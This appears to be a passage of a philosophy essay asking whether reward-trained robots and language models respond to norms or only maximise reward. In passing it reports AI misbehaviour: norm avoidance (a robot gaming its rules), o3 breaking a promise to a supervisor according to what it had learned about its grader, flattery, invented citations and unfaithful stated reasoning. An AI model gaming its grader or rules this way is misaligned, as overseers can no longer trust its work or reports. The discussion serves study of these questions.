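Some researchers give the legislator's job to a part of the system. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) treats Pinocchio as an agent that will do anything for a reward, and Jiminy Cricket as the outside conscience it needs. In one earlier design that the paper builds on, a judging component decides whether the agent acted ethically, turns that judgement into a number and combines it with the reward for the agent's main task. In another, stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police each contribute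 arguments about what the agent may do. People can dispute those arguments, but an agent that learns only from the resulting numbers would respond in the same way if a random process had produced the same numbers.

Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game the norms it is given. For example, a robot that may use the lift only when the stairs are blocked might learn to block the stairs. Holmes's bad man would do the same if it were easy enough, and legislators have always had to draft exceptions with such people in mind.

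But the comparison between engineer and legislator is imperfect. A tenant can ask why the law should bind him, and a legislator usually has to obey his own statutes. The engineer also has more power over the robot than any legislator has over tenants. Petrażycki hoped that people would one day be so well disposed that they no longer needed law. The engineer achieves something similar when she ends the training and the robot keeps delivering parcels without reward, yet we wouldn't say it has recognised what it ought to do.

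### A goal the system can fail to reach

The late version of o3 adapted its behaviour to what it had learned about its grader, so reward was sometimes a goal for it in the third sense. Descriptive instrumental rationality is enough to explain this. The critic has to show that the model was also subject to a norm. One sign of this would be an ability to count a failure to reach the goal as its own mistake.

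An agent can fall short of a goal without making a mistake. Suppose the delivery robot makes two wasted trips to the far depot. On the first, a landslide had closed the road that morning and nobody knew. On the second, the robot had a message in its memory that the depot was shut. Both trips earn no reward, and Q-learning lowers its estimate of the trip's value by the same rule each time. But a human driver would call the first trip bad luck and the second a mistake.

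An engineer could build a robot that made this distinction. After each trip, it would compare its choice with the best choice it could have made on the information it had, and revise its method of choosing only if the two differed. The robot would then have a standard for its own choices, so a choice could be a mistake by the robot's standard and not only by the engineer's. But a reductionist can describe the comparison and the revision without saying that the robot ought to have chosen differently.

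In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay argued that no version of the instrumental norm is both possible to violate and reasonable to expect people to follow. The robot, for example, can't violate a norm of choosing the highest estimate. It can violate a norm of getting the highest return, but it would be unreasonable to expect it to follow that norm, because doing so would require it to foresee landslides. A norm of making good use of the available information seems to avoid both problems, at least for a system that can check its messages and sometimes doesn't. But Finlay also required that anyone who uses her reason can recognise the demand as legitimate, and a system that only compares and revises has no view about whether a demand is legitimate.

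### Writing "maximise reward" into the reward

Suppose the critic convinces the engineer that her robot lacks a norm, because she has given it rewards without telling it to maximise them. The following invented calculation shows what happens if she tries to supply that norm by adding more reward.

Let V(π) be the return the robot can expect from policy π. The engineer now adds a bonus for maximising reward. At every step the robot receives an extra k times whatever it has just earned, where k is greater than 0. Each reward r becomes r + kr, or (1 + k)r. Since a return is a sum of rewards, the new value of every policy is

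V′(π) = (1 + k)V(π)

Since 1 + k is positive, V′(π₁) > V′(π₂) if and only if V(π₁) > V(π₂). The bonus raises the value of good policies but does not change the ranking. The table shows the two depots with k = 0.5.

| Bonuses added | Value of near depot | Value of far depot | Program picks the highest | Program picks the lowest | Program has no step for picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.8 | Far | Near | Stays put |
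| One | 1.5 | 2.7 | Far | Near | Stays put |
| Two | 2.25 | 4.05 | Far | Near | Stays put |
| Three | 3.375 | 6.075 | Far | Near | Stays put |

A robot that picks the highest value doesn't need the bonus, and the other two robots don't benefit from it. This is like Carroll's dialogue, where Achilles keeps adding premises for a Tortoise who doesn't draw the conclusion. The bonus has no effect because it only rescales the reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that the reward representing a set of preferences is unique up to a positive scale factor, so r and (1 + k)r represent the same preferences.

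Scaling the reward does change what some systems do. Engineers often train language models with a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty. If p₀(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) is the reward and β is the size of the penalty, the new probability is

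p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy then gives the first answer with a probability of about 0.73. If k = 1, the rewards become 2 and 0, and the probability rises to about 0.88. As *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes explicit, only the ratio of the penalty to the scale of the reward matters, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that a badly chosen reward scale can drastically worsen performance in methods that favour varied behaviour, whereas in conventional reinforcement learning the best policy doesn't depend on the scale.

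In these cases the system maximises reward minus a penalty, or reward plus a bonus for variety. The extra reward changes the balance between the two parts. If the engineer instead added k times the whole quantity, the probability would stay at 0.73. So the illustration holds as long as the bonus is for maximising whatever the system already maximises.

The engineer can't add reward in place of a mechanism for choosing, just as Achilles can't add premises in place of inferring. But that doesn't make the mechanism an objective norm. It is a few lines of code, and she could change "highest" to "lowest". If she did, we might say that the robot was no longer doing what she wanted, but not that it was violating a requirement that had always applied to it.

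### An argument that optimisers can't respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems built on optimisation can't be governed by norms. To be governed by norms, Sarma says, a system must treat some boundaries as ones it may not cross, rather than weighing them against benefits. It must also be able to stop when such a boundary is threatened, even if going on would score best. In Sarma's example, an aircraft's instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps looking for the best solution, but the human pilot stops relying on the instruments because it is impermissible to continue.

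A regress supports the second requirement. If a monitor has to work out whether the system's processing has gone wrong, the monitor's own processing may have gone wrong too. It then needs a second monitor, which needs a third, and so on. Sarma concludes that the alarm can't result from an inference and must interrupt the system directly, as pain makes someone pull a hand off a stove. Sarma also gives the example of a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer when its software hangs.

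The Tortoise's case already suggested that some of what a reasoner does can't be a further premise. But a watchdog timer, like the robot's selection step, is not an objective norm. So even if Sarma is right about what a system needs to respond to norms, this regress ends in a mechanism, which a reductionist can accept.

Sarma then argues that large language models can't meet either requirement. Developers commonly train them on human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings and gives each answer a single number, and training makes answers with high numbers more likely. Sarma infers that any value can be traded for another, so if accuracy is worth 100, the system will sacrifice it for 101 units of user satisfaction.

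This happens only if satisfaction can reach 101. If it is never worth more than 10, no amount of it outweighs a guaranteed loss of accuracy. The system would still accept a 5% risk of inaccuracy to gain 10, because the expected loss is only 5. But people who regard a boundary as absolute also accept small risks of crossing it. For example, a doctor who would never knowingly harm a patient still prescribes drugs that occasionally cause harm.

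The first requirement also excludes much of what we ordinarily call responding to norms. Suppose the woman who promised to keep a child dry meets an injured cyclist and takes him to hospital instead. She has set her promise against his need, and she will probably apologise to the child. It would be odd to say that she can't respond to the norm of keeping promises because she allowed something to outweigh it. (Sarma could reply that she must have some boundaries she won't trade, even if this promise isn't one of them.)

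Sarma's argument depends most on the claim that language models are "constitutive" optimisers, meaning that maximising an objective function determines every internal step and output. Without this premise, the argument would also apply to people, who pursue money and status and whose brains evolution shaped by selecting for reproductive success. Sarma answers that evolution produced mechanisms that now work by their own logic. People don't calculate reproductive success when they act, and the mechanisms in their brains can override the pull of a reward.

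A defender of language models can say the same about them. Training selected their internal connections for earning reward, but those connections may now operate independently of it. In ordinary use, a model computes probabilities for the next piece of text and usually draws from them, without needing to compute a reward. The agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of the level acquired a disposition that was not part of its reward function, which gave reward only for getting the coin. This contradicts Sarma's claim that any disposition acquired in this kind of training is "by definition, a weighted component of the reward function".

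Sarma's own objection to a theory in neuroscience also applies to describing any language model as maximising something. Some neuroscientists describe everything people do as minimising a quantity called free energy, and Sarma dismisses this because so flexible a description fits any behaviour. If a system counts as an optimiser whenever its behaviour can be described this way, people are optimisers too. If "optimiser" instead describes how a system works, many trained models may not be optimisers in Sarma's sense. The argument is stronger against the delivery robot, which does pick the highest number at every step.

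Sarma thinks that outside observers can establish from a system's behaviour that it lacks the alarm, but never that it has one. As evidence of its absence, Sarma cites models that flatter users and invent facts, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. People also flatter and invent things, but Sarma regards this as a failure to use a capacity they have, and regards a model's failure as mathematically necessary. That distinction is based on the premise about optimisation, not on the failures themselves.

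### What "reason" means in a formalism

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, are more willing to apply normative words to such systems. They ask which normative categories fit each standard part of a reinforcement learning system, without building an agent. For this exercise, they treat the reward function as representing the agent's self-interest. An action in a given state is then good for the agent if its reward is positive, and right if it belongs to the best policy.

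They also consider treating rewards as reasons. On this proposal, the fact that an action has a positive reward in some state is a reason to do it there, and the fact that it has a negative reward is a reason against it. They see two problems. First, there are usually several reasons for and against an action, but a standard system supplies only one number. Second, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, whereas rewards are just numbers that we can always add up. Someone deciding whether to smoke or go for a run has to consider pleasure, discomfort and health, which a single reward of −3 for smoking would not distinguish.

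Knoks and Slavkovik's most important remark for the question of regress is that the reward function provides a standard only together with an "implicit call to maximize". Brożek could point to this call as the norm that remains unreduced, but it belongs to the people judging the system. We can say that a chess program ought to have moved its bishop without thinking that the program has accepted the aim of winning, or that anyone is obliged to win at chess.

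The standard also depends entirely on which function someone chose. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", a toy problem by David Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake people a cake or to kill them, but can ask a companion first. The "true" ethical function gives 1 for baking in one state and 3 for killing three people in the other. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, if we take the function literally, killing is the morally right action in the second state. So an "ought" defined this way is relative to a function, much as Finlay thinks every "ought" is relative to an end, and merely writing the function down doesn't bind anyone to it.

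Other researchers have built agents that use reasons of a different kind. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a reason is the premise of a default rule, a rule that allows exceptions. The agent's "reason theory" consists of these rules and an order of priority among them. In the main example, one rule derives an obligation to wait in front of a bridge from certain facts, and another derives an obligation to rescue someone from the fact that they are drowning. When the agent can't do both, it settles on a set of obligations it can meet, and the program removes every action that conflicts with them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a version that chooses between the conflicting rules at random. In a worked case, the agent can still move left, right or up, pull someone out of the water, or do nothing.

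These reasons resemble human reasons more than rewards do. People explain why they jumped into the water by saying that someone was drowning, and the agent won't trade the resulting obligation for a higher score. But the drowning is a "reason" in the formal sense because it is the premise of one of the agent's rules. If the rule had required pushing people in, the same fact would have been a reason to push. The formalism therefore describes something like a motivating reason, and whether the rule is good is a separate question.

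As in the experiment with the bonus, suppose someone adds a rule that the agent ought to fulfil any obligation its other rules create. This rule creates no new obligations, so the program removes the same actions as before. The agent complies because its program runs only the actions that are left. Sarma would call this external management, and takes the same view of a recent design that keeps moral reasoning in a separate module. But the watchdog timer in Sarma's example is external too, and it isn't clear how closely a mechanism has to be built in to count as the agent's own.

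### Systems that can ask why the score matters

Unlike the delivery robot and the agent at the bridge, a language model working on a task can write, "The grader will prefer this answer, but why should that matter?" It then seems to be in the position of the woman with the umbrella. The argument against reductionism was about facts offered to somebody who has to decide what to do, and a system that deliberates in words fits that description better than the robot or the agent does.

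The model might answer its own question by writing that it ought to seek a high score because its developer wants it to. This doesn't yet explain what it does next, since it might write the sentence and not act on it, as the Tortoise accepted each premise and inferred nothing. Sarma cites research by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that models often write plausible reasoning for answers that something else had influenced. People do this too, but it means we can't treat what a model writes about what it ought to do as evidence of what causes its behaviour.

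If a model's answer to why its score matters affects what it does, the explanation of its behaviour doesn't end with reward. A model that found no good answer and stopped seeking a high score would be responding to something besides the score. The critic would say it had responded to a norm. The reductionist would say it had a disposition to drop goals it couldn't justify, perhaps acquired from the many people whose arguments it was trained on. Both would have to give up the simple claim that the model maximises reward.

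We could test whether a model treats a norm as binding by checking what its behaviour depends on. In the experiment with o3, how often the late version broke its promise to a supervisor depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A model that treated the promise as binding should have broken it at about the same low rate whatever the grader preferred. Its behaviour should also have depended on whether the supervisor had released it from the promise, which the researchers didn't vary. A further experiment could vary both the grader's preferences and whether the supervisor had released the model.

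| Why the model keeps its promise | Does the grader's preference make a difference? | Does release from the promise make a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the grader's approval | Yes | No |
| Training gave it a fixed habit | No | No |
| It treats the promise as binding | No | Yes |

The researchers would have to make sure that the model didn't expect the grader to care about the release, or the first row would look like the third. They would also want to know whether the model applies the norm in situations unlike its training, such as whether it admits to a broken promise that nobody else has noticed, and whether it avoids tricks like provoking the supervisor into releasing it. Hart thought that people who accept a rule criticise others as well as themselves for breaking it, so the researchers could also check whether the model does this. The evidence would be more convincing still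 if they could find the model's internal representation of the promise, suppress it, and see the behaviour change.

Even if a model passed all these tests, a reductionist could say that it had only a complicated disposition that is sensitive to promises and releases but not to graders. That would be true, but he says the same about people. The tests would show that the model treats a norm as binding, which is a fact about the model. Petrażycki's tenant also treated his debt as binding, and we could still ask whether he really had to pay.

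### If the engineer is trained on reward too

A reductionist might try to remove the engineer's special position by explaining her in the same way as her robot. Silver and his co-authors proposed that maximising reward might account for both natural and artificial intelligence, and Timothy Schroeder explained human desires by a learning signal in the brain. On a view of this kind, the engineer chose a reward of 2 because of what her own brain had learned to find rewarding, so she is no longer the "super-human" of Brożek's complaint.

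Nobody designed the reward system in the brain of the engineer who sets the agent's reward. It evolved, and evolution has no aims for which it needs reasons. The series of designers therefore ends in a causal process, and we don't need a first designer who knew what everybody ought to want.

The total view could easily become empty, because we can invent a reward to fit any behaviour. To explain the engineer's choice, we have to identify a signal in her brain independently of what she chose and show that it shaped her habits. And reward may not be the best way to describe every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends that researchers also consider goals stated as constraints or in the language of logic, and even open-ended ones. If some of the engineer's goals are like that, a theory based only on reward leaves them out.

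Suppose, though, that the total view is true. Its defender can then explain why the engineer chose 2, and also why he himself believes the total view. A belief can be caused by someone's reward history and still be true, so explaining his own belief this way doesn't refute him. If his teachers rewarded him for getting things right, that history even makes his beliefs more likely to be true. He also avoids a performative contradiction, because he can explain reasons for belief without denying that they exist.

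But the engineer may still ask whether she should set the reward to 2 or to 1. The defender can predict her choice from her history, or tell her which number will get her what she wants. If she replies that she knows what she wants and is asking whether to pursue it, he can't answer her by explaining in more detail how she came to want it. He needs an account of what it is for her to have a reason, and a good account would work just as well without the theory of reward.
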